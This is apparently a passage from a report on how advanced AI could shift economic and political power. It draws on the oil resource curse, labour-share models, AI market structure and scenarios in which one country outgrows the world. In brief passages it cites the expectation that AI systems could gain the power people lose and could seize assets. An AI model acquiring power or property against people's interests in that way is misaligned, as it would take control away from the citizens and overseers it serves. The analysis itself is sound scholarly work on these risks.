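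Andersen and Ross (2014), in *The Big Oil Change*, replied that oil states should be compared with states without oil rather than with their own past. Many oil states became somewhat more democratic after the 1970s, but states without oil democratized much more in the same years. Using Haber and Menaldo's data, they found that dictatorships with and without significant oil became democracies at almost the same rate between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, those without significant oil did so at more than twice the rate of those with it, and at five times the rate when only states with more than $500 of oil income per head were counted as producers.

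They attribute the change to nationalisation. Until the 1970s, a few foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in poorer countries. In one study they cite, host governments' share of profits rose from 50% in the early 1960s to 98% by 1974. Data from before nationalisation cannot show what oil revenue does for a government, because most governments received so little of it.

The estimated effect is fairly small, and it depends on when the change is assumed to have happened. An extra $2,618 of oil income per head lowers a state's democracy score by 1 point out of 100 over five years if the change came in 1980, and by 4.7 points if it came in 1984. Oil explains about 3% of the changes in democracy within the producing states after 1984. Andersen and Ross think their method understates the effect because it averages dictatorships, which oil helps to survive, with democracies, on which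 other studies find no average effect.

Researchers still dispute whether oil harms democracy. O'Connor, Blanco and Nugent, in *Does Oil Hinder Democratic Development?*, found no robust long-run effect of oil income per head on three measures of democracy and civil liberty. Smith and Waldner, in *Rethinking the Resource Curse*, argue that the resource curse is largely confined to the monarchies of the Arabian Peninsula. Oil helped some of the smallest monarchies become separate states when a larger neighbour might otherwise have absorbed them, which biases comparisons with the rest of the world. Smith and Waldner think oil may even have helped new democracies elsewhere to last. Mexico and Indonesia both became democratic while producing a lot of oil.

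The best-supported claim in this dispute is that oil revenue has probably helped some autocratic governments stay in power since about 1980. There is little evidence that oil revenue usually takes power away from citizens who already have it.

### Norway, Kuwait and two dictators

When Norway found large oil reserves in 1969, it had been a stable democracy since its independence in 1905, with honest officials and an active press. It saved much of the oil revenue in a public fund, which was worth over $1.7 trillion in 2025, or more than $300,000 for each Norwegian. But oil provides only about 30% of the government's revenue, which is below Luciani's line. The government still needs a working population to pay for most of what it does.

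Kuwait is far above the threshold. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2008), oil accounted for more than 90% of government income, yet the country had lively parliamentary elections. Before oil, Kuwait's rulers had relied on local merchants for money, and Jill Crystal, whom Ross cites, found that oil made the government less accountable to them. Parliament has had real influence at times, but the ruling family shut it from 1976 to 1981 and from 1986 to 1992, and suspended it again in 2024. Oil and foreign investments paid for the government throughout, so they cannot explain why parliament was open only in some years.

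Kuwait also shows that doing work the economy needs can bring little power. About two-thirds of its residents are foreigners, who do most of the work outside the government. The economy would stop without them, but they have no vote, and the state can deport and replace those who protest. Most employed citizens have government jobs, and they have more influence than the foreigners even though the economy needs their work less.

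Oman and Equatorial Guinea had similar resource income per head, a little over $8,000 a year between 1995 and 2014, and each was ruled by a single autocrat from the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109. Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog attribute such differences to the threat of revolt. Oman's sultan came to power during a serious rebellion and spent heavily on public services. This fits Acemoglu and Robinson's view that rulers make concessions when they fear revolt, although Omanis got hospitals and schools without gaining control of the government.

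Even a rentier state needs some people's work. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike against the shah, and output fell from nearly 6 million barrels a day to less than 2 million. They were a tiny part of the workforce, but the government could not replace them quickly, so their work was a kind of chokepoint. The shah also depended on the army, on which he had spent much of his oil revenue. Its commanders declared themselves neutral in February 1979, and the monarchy fell.

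### From oil to AI

In *The Intelligence Curse* (2025), Luke Drago and Rudolf Laine extend the argument from oil to AI. They argue that governments and companies invest in people because people earn them money and can threaten their hold on power. If AI does the work more cheaply, schools and good salaries no longer bring a return. Governments would live on taxes from AI companies and their suppliers. By default, most people would be unable to support themselves.

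Drago and Laine expect this curse to be stronger than the one they attribute to oil. Oil runs out, which gives exporters a reason to develop other industries, whereas AI keeps improving. An oil state also still needs soldiers and officials, whom AI and robots could replace. They also think that better surveillance would let a government spot nearly every serious threat, and that cheap armed drones could make uprisings hopeless. Rulers would then lose the motive that Eibl and Hertog identify for spending more on public services, which is fear of such threats.

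Kulveit and colleagues put less weight on rulers' motives. They argue that economies and states serve human needs fairly well partly because these systems cannot run without people, and that this could change without anyone planning it. A company that leaves decisions to AI may outcompete one that insists on human approval, and governments may face the same pressure from rival states. Kulveit and colleagues also expect AI systems to gain much of the power that people lose, whereas *The Intelligence Curse* is mainly about the people who own and govern those systems.

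Kulveit and colleagues centre their account on the labour share, the fraction of national income paid for work. They note that it has stayed around 60% in the United States for more than a century, and they describe a future in which it gradually falls towards zero. In what they call relative disempowerment, people might still grow richer through investments or government payments, but would have less say in what the economy produces. In the worse case, absolute disempowerment, AI systems would outbid people for land and energy until many could not afford necessities.

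Kulveit and colleagues describe two limits that a government faces because it relies on human police and soldiers. It cannot treat the families and neighbours of its own forces too badly, and soldiers can refuse orders. Automated forces would weaken both limits. Events in 2011 give this some support. Tunisia's army did not save President Ben Ali from mass protests, and he fled. Bahrain's monarchy, which had recruited many of its police from abroad, brought in troops from Saudi Arabia and crushed a large uprising. These foreign police had fewer ties to the protesters, as automated forces would. The comparison is imperfect, because foreign police are still human and Bahrain's rulers also had the support of part of the population.

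The history of oil suggests that it matters who receives the profits. If Andersen and Ross are right, oil did little to protect dictators when foreign companies kept much of the money. AI profits would likewise protect a ruler only if the government taxed them or owned the companies. Profits that stayed with AI companies could still buy influence, but the companies would need the government's protection or forces of their own.

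*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of these gradual scenarios, points out that they all assume uninterrupted progress in AI. If progress stalled when a government had automated most of its work but still relied on people to repair power stations, the government would remain vulnerable to a strike, as the shah was.

### Votes, pensions, shares and constitutions

Citizens might keep their power even if the state no longer needs their work, because neither the vote nor the right to sue the government depends on having a job. The studies that find no average effect of oil on existing democracies support this view. But these rights can fail to protect citizens, as they did in Venezuela. Oil arguably helped to finance the country's democracy for decades, but after 1999 Hugo Chávez used an elected majority and oil money to take control of the courts and other institutions. In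 2024 his successor, Nicolás Maduro, stayed in office after an election that he had lost, according to the opposition's copies of the tally sheets. Formal power has to be enforced, and every democracy so far has relied for this on large numbers of officials, soldiers and voters who could refuse to cooperate. Kulveit and colleagues expect elections to continue but to matter less as politicians rely on AI to write, interpret and carry out the law.

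Pensioners seem to keep political power even though most of them no longer work. The average OECD country spends about 8% of GDP on public pensions, and politicians are afraid to cut them. This would refute a theory in which governments care only about taxes, but Drago and Laine also allow for the power of votes. Workers also have reasons to defend pensions, because they expect to retire and have parents to support, so pensioners don't show what would happen if nearly everyone stopped working. Kuwaiti citizens are a closer comparison, since most of them receive salaries that the government could stop paying without losing much output. They live well and have kept some influence, but they couldn't keep their parliament open.

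Citizens might also live on capital, either through their own shares or a public fund. Norway's oil fund shows that a democracy can save a windfall for everyone. *The Intelligence Curse* objects that a state that taxed AI companies to pay its citizens an income could fall behind its rivals. Norway has taxed oil profits at 78% for decades and still has an oil industry, but oil companies have to drill where the oil is, while an AI company may be able to move its computers.

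Ownership also depends on the law. In 2016 Alaska's governor cut the state's yearly oil-fund payment to residents to $1,022, about half what the usual formula would have given, and the state's supreme court upheld the cut. Alaskans could at least vote against him. Russia's seizure of Yukos showed that even a large shareholding is worth little when an autocratic government wants to take it. Owning capital therefore protects citizens well against poverty as long as they have political power, but it is a weak substitute for that power.

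The most promising reply is that a country can fix its institutions before the money arrives. Acemoglu and Robinson's model gives a reason to do it early, because people can demand lasting rights only while they still have actual power. Drago and Laine themselves cite a 2019 study by Masi and Ricciuti, which found that most states became less democratic after discovering oil, but states that were already fairly democratic did not. Drago and Laine still consider Norway's path hard to follow, since few states are as well governed.

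Existing democracies nonetheless start from a position closer to Norway's. The oil evidence suggests that AI revenue would do more to keep present dictatorships in power than to end established democracies. That is a weaker prediction than either work makes. But no oil-rich democracy has replaced its workers, officials, police and soldiers at the same time, so the evidence cannot show that democratic institutions would survive that change.

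### Whether the labour share has a threshold

Nobody has found a labour share below which citizens lose their power. The resource-curse studies measured oil exports, oil income or government revenue, and none tested the labour share. Their cut-offs, such as $500 of oil income per head, are definitions. Andersen and Ross suggest that oil-producing autocracies passed a "critical threshold" of financial strength in the mid to late 1970s, but they give no number and say they cannot prove it.

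Luciani's 40% line doesn't translate into a fixed labour share either. If a government taxes only income, and we treat all non-wage income as if it were oil money, the labour share at which taxes on that income supply 40% of revenue depends on the tax rates.

| Tax rate on wages compared with other income | Labour share at which other income supplies 40% of revenue |
|---|---|
| The same | 60% |
| Twice as high | about 43% |
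| Three times as high | about 33% |

If the rates were equal, the United States would already be at the threshold. The comparison also stretches Luciani's definition. That definition covered money from abroad, but most profits in a large economy come from firms that employ and sell to its own people.

A falling labour share is better treated as a sign that the risk to citizens' power is rising. The fall matters more if the government can also replace its police and officials, if citizens already have no vote, or if no remaining group of workers can stop something essential. Iran's oil workers had a lot of power despite receiving a tiny share of national income, while Kuwait's foreign workers have very little although the economy depends on them.

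Drago and Laine suggest watching government revenue instead. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of revenue in the average OECD country in 2022. Drago and Laine say the curse will be taking hold when taxes on AI and related companies make up a share of revenue similar to that of natural resources in Norway (about 30%), the Democratic Republic of the Congo (about a third) or Saudi Arabia (75%). Norway and the Congo have nearly the same share, although Norway is one of the world's most secure democracies and the Congo has had decades of war and authoritarian rule.

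## How advanced AI could move output between firms, states, workers and owners

No government could fund itself by taxing AI companies at their present size. Axios's *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) relies on unnamed sources, and Reuters' *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) relies on a single source for its end-of-July figure. The two companies' combined revenue is about $135 billion a year, or roughly 0.1% of world output at market exchange rates. The table shows how much that revenue would have to grow if world output stayed at $128 trillion.

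| Share of world output | Revenue needed | Multiple of present revenue | Years if revenue triples annually | Years if it doubles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $1.3 trillion | 9.5 | 2.0 | 3.2 |
| 10% | $12.8 trillion | 95 | 4.1 | 6.6 |
| 50% | $64 trillion | 474 | 5.6 | 8.9 |

The top AI companies have recently been tripling their revenue each year, according to *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* (2026), a report by the US president's Council of Economic Advisers. Growth that fast rarely lasts, and Amazon sustained it for only two years. The last row would also require AI companies to do most of the world's work. Workers earn a little over half of world output, so companies that replaced all of them and charged the same wages would take in about 50% of it.

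Revenue overstates these companies' share of output, as it does for carmakers. Suppose a developer sells $70 billion of AI services and buys $60 billion of computing power and other inputs. Its value added is $10 billion, less than 0.01% of world output, and if it pays its staff $15 billion, it loses $5 billion. Much of the developers' revenue goes to suppliers. Fortune reports that Nvidia, which designs most of the chips that run AI, sold $89 billion of data-centre products in the three months to July 2026. That is a yearly rate of about $356 billion, more than two and a half times the two developers' combined revenue.

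### Who keeps the gains

Suppose an AI system can do legal work that clients used to pay $100 for, and running it costs $2. A company with the only such system could charge nearly $100 and keep most of the $98 saved. If two companies sold equally good systems and competed on price, they would undercut each other until the price was close to $2, and the gain would go to law firms and eventually to their clients. But if both companies needed a chip that only one firm made, the chipmaker could raise its price until it had most of the $98.

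Customers have usually received most of the gains from new technology. The economist William Nordhaus estimated in 2004 that American innovators kept about 2% of the benefit of their innovations between 1948 and 2001. AI prices have also fallen unusually fast. The Council of Economic Advisers cites estimates that they fall at least 9-fold a year, and up to 900-fold for some models. If the price of a given quality of work falls 9-fold while a company's revenue triples, the company is selling 27 times as much of that work. AI could therefore do a large part of the world's work while its developers receive a small share of the world's income.

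*Concentrating intelligence* (Korinek and Vipra, 2025) describes fierce competition between AI developers and forces that could end it. A developer pays once to train a model and can then serve more customers, across many industries, at little extra cost, so a larger developer can spread the training cost over more sales. One or two firms could come to dominate the market, as happened in web search. A company that dominates a neighbouring market, such as cloud computing, could also buy a developer or favour its own models. However, a chatbot's users gain little when other people join, so a developer lacks one of the main advantages of a large social network.

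The number of developers that the market can support depends on whether revenue grows faster than training costs. The cost of training a leading model rose about 2.4-fold a year between 2016 and 2024, and xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, cost about $490 million to train. If costs keep rising at that rate, total revenue triples each year and developers can spend a constant share of it on training, the market can support 25% more developers each year. If revenue only doubles, the number falls by a sixth each year.

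Open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, limit how long a developer can charge a high price. A developer with a three-month lead would have to earn $163 million a month above its running costs to recover $490 million before an open-weight model catches up. With a one-year lead, it would need $41 million a month. The research institute Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models were about three months behind the best closed ones on average. In September 2026, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, while the Chinese company Xiaomi reported 46.3 for its open-weight MiMo-V2.6-Pro. These scores show a substantial gap in ability but can't be converted directly into months. Even a short lead can be valuable if customers will pay a great deal for a task that only the newest model can do, such as designing a drug.

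If AI work becomes cheap, the inputs it needs, such as chips, electricity, land and factories, may become more valuable. A high market share does not by itself show who will profit. Akimitsu cites research showing that concentration can rise because efficient firms win customers, and argues that the structure of the supply chain determines where market power can arise. Scarcity also lasts longer for some inputs than others. Companies can build more chip factories and power stations, which eventually lowers the profit on each, but the supply of land is nearly fixed.

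### How easily machines replace workers

The division of income between workers and owners depends on how easily capital can replace labour. Economists measure this with an elasticity of substitution, the percentage by which firms increase their machines per worker when wages rise by 1% relative to the cost of machines. The model of economic coercion uses a similar elasticity for foreign inputs.

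Suppose workers receive 60% of a country's income, and its stock of machines grows tenfold while its workforce and technology stay the same. The results below assume the same elasticity at every level of capital.

| Elasticity | Output multiplied by | Wages multiplied by | Labour share afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.4 | 94% |
| 1 | 2.5 | 2.5 | 60% |
| 2 | 3.5 | 1.9 | 32% |
| Unlimited | 4.6 | 1.0 | 13% |

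An elasticity below 1 describes machines that need people to operate them. A carpenter with ten hammers builds little more than a carpenter with two, so extra hammers become almost worthless and carpenters receive nearly all the income. When the elasticity is above 1, machines stay useful as they multiply, and their owners' share of income rises. Wages do not fall in any row of the table, so workers can lose most of their share of income without becoming poorer. But the table leaves out automation itself, which lets machines do tasks that only people could do before and can lower wages.

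*Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (Korinek and Suh, 2024) models automation in an economy where production requires many small tasks, which differ in how much computing a machine needs to do them. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do every task a person can. Machines can do all tasks that need less than a certain amount of computing, and that limit rises over time. The tasks are poor substitutes for one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, so a shortage of workers for the tasks machines can't yet do holds back the whole economy and keeps wages high.

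As machines take over more tasks, workers crowd into the rest. At some point there are as many workers on each remaining task as there are machines on each automated one. Further automation then pushes some workers into automated tasks, where they can earn no more than a machine. If the economy has k machines for every worker, and a machine does as much work as a person, this happens when the automated fraction of tasks reaches

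k / (k + 1)

The paper's simulations start with 4.6 machines per worker and 61% of tasks automated. Without further investment, wages would fall to the machine level once 82% of tasks were automated, even though nearly a fifth would still need people. In the model, investment raises this threshold, which would be 90% with nine machines per worker. Wages therefore depend on how fast investment grows relative to automation, as the four scenarios show.

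| Scenario | Automation | Output | Wages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | 1% of the remaining tasks each year | Grows about 2% a year | Rise with output |
| Baseline AGI | All tasks within 20 years | Growth reaches 18% a year | Rise slightly, then collapse |
| Aggressive AGI | All tasks within 5 years | Growth accelerates sooner | Collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Many tasks soon, the rest slowly | Continues to grow | Collapse, then recover from about year 9 |

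With the paper's starting values, the collapse leaves wages about 64% below their initial level. Wages then stay at that level while output keeps growing, so the labour share falls towards zero.

The 18% growth rate follows almost directly from the values Korinek and Suh chose. In their fully automated economy, machines produce output worth half their value each year. Subtracting 10% for wear and 4% for savers' impatience leaves 36%, and dividing by 2, which represents people's reluctance to postpone consumption, gives 18%. If machines produced only 30% of their value, growth would be 8%. The simulation shows that full automation could greatly raise growth, but it is weak evidence for any particular rate.

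Scarce resources make the outlook worse for workers. When Korinek and Suh add to their model a fixed resource, such as land or minerals, that accounts for 10% of income, wages peak after about ten years even in the business-as-usual scenario. After 25 years they fall to the machine level, because the scarce resource makes it less worthwhile to build more machines. Society can slow this process by reserving some jobs for people. If enough work is reserved for judges, priests and others whom people prefer to be human, wages can keep rising after full automation becomes technically possible.

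### Would capital owners end up with everything?

In 2013 the economist Thomas Piketty argued that wealth tends to become more concentrated unless taxes or shocks such as wars reverse this, partly because the rich save more and earn higher returns. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) think he was wrong about the past but will probably be right once AI and robots can do all work. They cite a review of 2,419 estimates which found that, at least in the United States, capital does not easily replace labour. When the rich accumulated capital in the past, they therefore raised wages and lowered their own returns, which counteracted the concentration of wealth. This would no longer happen under full automation.

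Inequality would then depend on who owned capital at the start. The Gini coefficient measures inequality on a scale from 0, when everyone has the same amount, to 1, when one person has everything. It is 0.42 for American incomes before redistribution, 0.75 for wealth and above 0.9 for publicly traded shares. If all income came from capital and everyone's wealth earned the same return, the coefficient for income would rise to about 0.75. The highest national income coefficient on record is 0.63, for South Africa in 2014. Trammell and Patel expect the American coefficient to go above 0.75, because poorer people's wealth is mostly in houses, which would gain little from automation, and because large investors can buy into private companies that small savers cannot.

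Differences in saving could then widen the gap indefinitely. Suppose two families start with equal fortunes and both earn 10% a year, but one reinvests all its earnings and the other only half. After 50 years, the first family is about ten times richer. If returns were 20%, it would be nearly 80 times richer.

Trammell and Patel conclude that a global, progressive tax on capital would be essentially the only way to stop extreme inequality. It would have to be global because owners could move their investment to countries with lower taxes. If an investor started with equal capital in two countries and put all new profits into the one with lower taxes, they would have twice as much there as in the other after about a decade at a 5% return, or in less than a year at a 100% return.

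In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (Economic Forces, 2026), the economist Brian Albrecht disputes both the claim that the labour share will go to zero and the claim that a capital tax is the only remedy. He objects that the argument mixes several questions, including how easily machines replace workers, how quickly equipment wears out and who ultimately pays a tax. Wear matters because owners have to replace machines before they can spend the profits. If machines earn 80 out of an output of 100, but replacing old ones costs 50, the owners have 30 left and the workers have 20. Capital then receives 60% of the income available to spend, compared with 80% of total output.

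Who pays the tax also depends on the elasticity. While machines complement workers, a tax that discourages investment lowers wages, so workers bear part of the cost. If machines replace workers perfectly, extra investment does not raise wages (see the last row of the elasticity table), so this objection to the tax mostly disappears. The objection is therefore strongest before full automation and weakest in the case Trammell and Patel describe.

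Other economists accept part of the argument but don't predict that a few families will own everything. In the model of Moll, Rachel and Restrepo (2019), automation affects wealth as well as wages. It raises the return on wealth, which benefits people who already have some. Automation can therefore increase inequality even if it is far from complete. AI could also replace well-paid office workers who own shares, which might narrow the gap in wages while widening the gap in wealth.

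Extreme inequality need not mean poverty. If output grew tenfold, transferring 6% of it would give people as much as all wages do now in a country where the labour share is 60%. But somebody would have to impose and enforce that transfer. *Dos Capital*, a survey of the debate, says that people on both sides often leave key assumptions unstated. One of the largest is that property rights would survive. A prediction that today's investors will own most future wealth assumes that neither governments nor AI systems will seize their assets the way Russia's government seized Yukos.

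### Forecasts of modest growth

Most economists' growth forecasts for the next decade are far below 18% a year. *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (Cunningham, 2025) compares fourteen of them. Daron Acemoglu's is the lowest, at 0.07 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year. He assumes that AI can affect 20% of American work tasks and that firms will find it profitable to automate 23% of those, or 4.6% of all tasks. AI would save 27% of the labour cost of each automated task, or about 15.4% of its total cost, since wages are only part of the total. Multiplying 4.6% by 15.4% gives a productivity gain of 0.71% over ten years.

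Anyone can check each number in this method, but the result is very sensitive to them. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel used the same formula with different estimates from the research literature and got 0.68 points a year, nearly ten times Acemoglu's result. Acemoglu's 23% comes from a study of computer vision, which is a poor guide to what language models can do profitably. His formula also leaves out new products and faster scientific research. The high forecasts depend at least as much on their assumptions. Epoch AI's GATE model gives growth of 30% a year by 2035 under its default settings, but its lead author, Ege Erdil, does not expect growth that fast by then.

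AI investment raised American GDP at an annual rate of 1.3% in the first half of 2025. This does not rule out the lowest forecasts, though the Council of Economic Advisers suggests that it already seems to. Acemoglu's forecast is about productivity, and building data centres adds to GDP while construction lasts, whether or not the AI in them makes anyone more productive. Slow adoption gives his forecast some support. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that 22% of American firms were using AI, up from 18% eight months earlier.

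AI could shift a lot of income even if it adds little to growth. If AI does work for $95 that people used to do for $100, society saves only $5, but $95 of income moves from workers to the owners of AI and its suppliers. A forecast that AI will add 1% to output is therefore little help in predicting how existing output will be divided.

### Where AI produces output and who owns it

The Council of Economic Advisers asks whether AI could cause a second "Great Divergence", like the one between industrialising countries and the rest in the nineteenth century. It puts the American share of the world's AI computing capacity at 74% in May 2025, with China second. A large American lead is likely, but the figure is rough because the underlying data cover only 10 to 20% of the capacity of the world's large computing clusters, and Chinese operators have reasons to keep theirs secret. The Council's report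 does not analyse AGI, and it is a government document that promotes "American AI dominance".

The American lead is smaller by other measures. American private investment in AI was $109 billion in 2024 and China's was $9 billion, but the Chinese public sector spent an estimated $56 billion in 2025. Seven countries had a model among the world's best 200 in late 2025, and the one furthest behind, Israel, trailed the United States by only 11 months. AI use is even more widespread. Middle-income countries accounted for half of the world's use of generative AI in 2024, and the United States accounted for only 19% of visits to ChatGPT in late 2025. Low-income countries, however, accounted for less than 1% of use.

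How much output a country loses by adopting AI late depends mainly on how much growth AI brings. Suppose two countries have equal output and would both grow by 2% a year without AI, but one starts to benefit from AI ten years before the other.

| Annual growth with AI | Late country's share of their combined output after ten years |
|---|---|
| 2.07%, using Acemoglu's estimate | 49.8% |
| 3.3%, using the top of the OECD's range | 47% |
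| 5.8%, using RAND's average difference | 41% |
| 18%, from Korinek and Suh's AGI scenarios | 19% |

The RAND row comes from *Quantifying AI's Economic Potential* (Sytsma, 2025), which compares an economy that uses autonomous AI agents with one that limits AI to tools. In the simulations, the economy with agents grew 3.8 percentage points faster on average and was about 3.6 times larger by 2045. But a few simulations with enormous growth raise both averages. The median difference was 2.6 points, which compounds to an economy only about 1.7 times larger. Sytsma assumes that developers solve AI's safety problems and that the transition has no major costs.

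Poor countries are likely to automate later than rich ones. A machine that replaces one worker and costs $20,000 a year saves money where workers earn $60,000 but not where they earn $3,000, and it needs reliable electricity. The economists Diego Comin and Martí Mestieri found that new technologies have been reaching poor countries sooner, but that the gap in how intensively countries use them has widened. Trammell and Patel add that poor countries have usually caught up by combining imported machines with cheap labour, and that cheap labour would no longer be an advantage under full automation. Exporters of natural resources might do better, but those resources now account for only about 5% of world income.

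A country can also produce a lot of AI output without owning it. American companies are helping to build large data centres in the United Arab Emirates. If one of these adds $10 billion of value a year, and $8 billion of that is profit for American owners, all $10 billion counts towards the Emirates' GDP, but the $8 billion counts towards American national income. Ireland already has a gap like this between GDP and national income. Foreign companies book so much profit there that its statisticians publish an adjusted measure of national income, which is well under two-thirds of GDP.

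Location and ownership give governments different kinds of power. The Emirates could tax an American company's data centre on its territory, cut off its electricity or seize it, while the United States could order the company to stop serving a customer or withhold replacement chips. Some of the profits may go to people in neither country, since foreigners own roughly a fifth of US stock. An American company's share of world output is therefore not the same as the United States' share, and the US government can use it only as far as it can tax or command the company.

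## Whether a lead in output can compound until one actor outgrows the rest

If one country benefits from AI ten years before the others, its share of world output rises for those ten years and then stops rising, because the others are then growing at the same rate. To outgrow all the others combined, a leader would have to keep growing faster than they do, which might happen if being larger made an economy grow faster.

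### When a larger economy grows faster

Growth is exponential when its rate stays constant. If two countries both grow by 3% a year and one starts with eight times the other's output, it will always have eight times as much. Growth is superexponential when its rate rises as the economy gets larger. In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that AGI could make growth superexponential. Today, a country can quickly turn extra output into more machines, but not into more workers. With AGI and capable robots, it could also quickly turn extra output into more labour, which would produce more output. He acknowledges that most economists do not expect AGI to speed up growth much.

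Davidson illustrates the idea with the equation

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is a country's output at the start, t is time and k sets the pace. The growth rate at any moment is k times output, so a country with twice the output grows twice as fast. The table shows two countries that start with 60 and 40% of the total and do not trade or copy each other, with k equal to 1.

| Time | Larger country's output | Smaller country's output | Larger country's share |
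|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60 | 0.40 | 60% |
| 1.0 | 1.50 | 0.67 | 69% |
| 1.5 | 6.00 | 1.00 | 86% |
| 1.6 | 15.00 | 1.11 | 93% |

Soon afterwards, at t = 1.67, the equation makes the larger country's output infinite, so it can describe growth only up to some physical limit. The smaller country nearly triples its output over the period but ends up with only 7% of the total.

Measuring the lead in years gives the same result. At 3% growth, a country whose output is 50% larger than another's is about 14 years ahead. If both follow the same accelerating path, it stays 14 years ahead. But once both countries' output doubles every two years, 14 years is seven doublings, and the leader produces 128 times as much.

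How long acceleration has to last depends on the size of the initial majority. Under Davidson's equation, the leader reaches 90% of the total only after world output has grown by the following amounts.

| Leader's share at the start | Growth in world output before it has 90% |
|---|---|
| 51% | 111-fold |
| 55% | 22-fold |
| 60% | 11-fold |
| 70% | 5-fold |

### Why the leader needs more than half

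The equation treats each country as if it grew alone. Countries that trade use one another's machines, materials and ideas, so the equation fits trading blocs better than single countries. The United States produces about a quarter of world output at market exchange rates. If it cut itself off, the countries with the other three-quarters could trade among themselves and outgrow it. A country or bloc can therefore outgrow the rest only if it starts with more than half of world output. The same threshold applies in peace as in the majority argument about war.

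Davidson doubts that a country with a quarter of world output could trade its way to a majority. The others could refuse to trade with it and leave it behind, so it has no strong threat to back a demand for better terms. But he thinks a lead in AI could take such a country past half. Britain's share of world output once rose eightfold. If American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, its share would rise from 25% to 73%.

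That comparison is weaker than it looks, because Britain's eightfold rise, from 1% to 8%, took place between 1500 and 1900, and Britain already had about 5% by 1820. If we count only the gain after 1820, the same method gives the United States about 36%.

A bloc could reach half of world output more easily than a single country could. Davidson adds up approximate shares for the United States (25%), the European Union (15%), Japan (4%), Britain (3%), Canada (2%) and Australia (1.5%), which total 50.5% at market exchange rates. At purchasing power parity, the same countries have well under half. Even at market rates, a bloc starting from 50.5% would need world output to grow about 220-fold to reach 90%.

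### Doing without the other countries

No country makes everything it needs. If the United States stopped trading, it would have to rediscover what ASML knows before it could make advanced chips. Davidson supposes that a sudden end to trade would cut every country's output to a third. A country with more than half of the total would still have more than half, and could then outgrow the others. It might not have to carry out a threat to stop trading, because the others might accept a trade deal that preserved its lead. Davidson thinks a gradual separation is more likely than a sudden one.

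The cost of separation depends on how fast the economy can recover. A country that loses two-thirds of its output needs about 1.6 doublings to regain it. That takes nearly 50 years if output doubles every 30 years, roughly as it has in recent history, but only seven weeks if it doubles every month. A government that expected monthly doublings might well accept the loss.

But the losses may be unequal. If the leader has 60% of output and loses two-thirds of it, while the others lose only a third of theirs, the leader's share falls to 43% and the others together produce more than it does. Chokepoints make this possible, because a leader that depends on foreign lithography machines and gallium could lose a larger share of its output from a break in trade than countries with smaller economies, at least until it learned to produce them itself.

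### Copying the leader

Davidson is least sure about technological diffusion, the spread of a leader's techniques through trade, copying, leaks or theft. A follower can buy a product and take it apart instead of having to invent the technology, as the leader did. Japan and China both grew faster than the United States for decades, partly by adopting existing methods. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training techniques. When OpenAI announced o1, an early model trained to reason at length before answering, the announcement itself helped others reproduce it.

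The leader's own companies would also spread its technology. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States. If German workers could use American AI to build better robots in German factories, firms in both countries would profit, and AI companies would compete to sell it. Germany would then have robots that could build more robots. To prevent this, the American government would have to ban sales that made the United States richer, so that it had a larger share of a smaller world output. Davidson thinks this would take unusual coordination within the United States, which might arise if a small group had seized power.

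Copying also has to keep pace with growth. Suppose two countries are identical except that one gets each new technology six months after the other.

| Time for output to double | Leader's share of their combined output |
|---|---|
| 30 years | 50.3% |
| 1 year | 59% |
| 3 months | 80% |
| 1 month | 98% |

At today's growth rates, a six-month delay in copying the leader's technology hardly matters, but if output doubled every month, the same delay would be enough to give the leader near-total dominance. Diffusion therefore protects followers only if the delay shrinks as growth speeds up. The delay probably would shrink if followers had good AI to do the copying. If they had to rely on human engineers, they might still need months to understand a product, and it could be obsolete by the time they had copied it.

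### Export controls

Davidson thinks the most likely way for anyone to outgrow the rest of the world is for the United States and its allies to extend their controls on AI chips so that authoritarian countries cannot get AGI. Chips are easier to control than ideas because a few companies make them in a few large factories.

During the Industrial Revolution, Britain tried to protect its lead by banning skilled workers from emigrating until 1824 and restricting exports of machinery until 1843. Samuel Slater, who had learned the cotton trade in an English mill, sailed for America in 1789 and was running copied spinning machines in Rhode Island by the end of 1790. American output passed Britain's in the 1870s. The controls may have slowed other countries, but they did not preserve Britain's lead.

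*Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) similarly argues that AI spreads unusually fast, partly because computing efficiency has improved so much. Running a model on a million tokens (word fragments) cost $20 in late 2022 and 7 cents about two years later. A follower with few chips can therefore soon afford what only the leader could two years earlier. But the leader can also do more with each chip, so falling costs help a follower reach a fixed level of ability without necessarily closing the gap.

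Governments that fall behind may try to take a rival's technology or block its development rather than wait for it to spread. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, advises the United States to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI technology if China develops it first, and to rehearse how it might intervene to stop China from developing AGI. A leading country whose rival had such plans would have to defend its laboratories as well as restrict its exports.

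### Splits inside the winning bloc

If 51 of 100 equal partners can outgrow the other 49, then 26 of those 51 can later outgrow the other 25. Anyone invited to join the 51 has to consider whether they would end up among those 25. Acemoglu and colleagues describe similar reasoning in juntas, where a weak member refuses to join a purge that would leave them alone with a stronger one.

Davidson suggests that a bloc might go ahead anyway because its members gamble, as coup plotters do, or use AI to make promises they could not break. He finds two other reasons more convincing. A shared ideology such as democracy could justify excluding the first group of outsiders without giving members a reason to exclude one another later. And if the leader is a single country, its government can stop half of the economy from breaking away.

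The second of these does not help an alliance. On Davidson's figures, the United States accounts for 25 of the Western bloc's 50.5 percentage points, or just under half. If the bloc outgrew everyone else, a small American gain would give the United States more than half of the bloc's output. European and Japanese governments would then have to trust the United States not to outgrow them in turn. They could now avoid depending on that trust by staying on good terms with countries outside the bloc.

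### Using a lead to claim space

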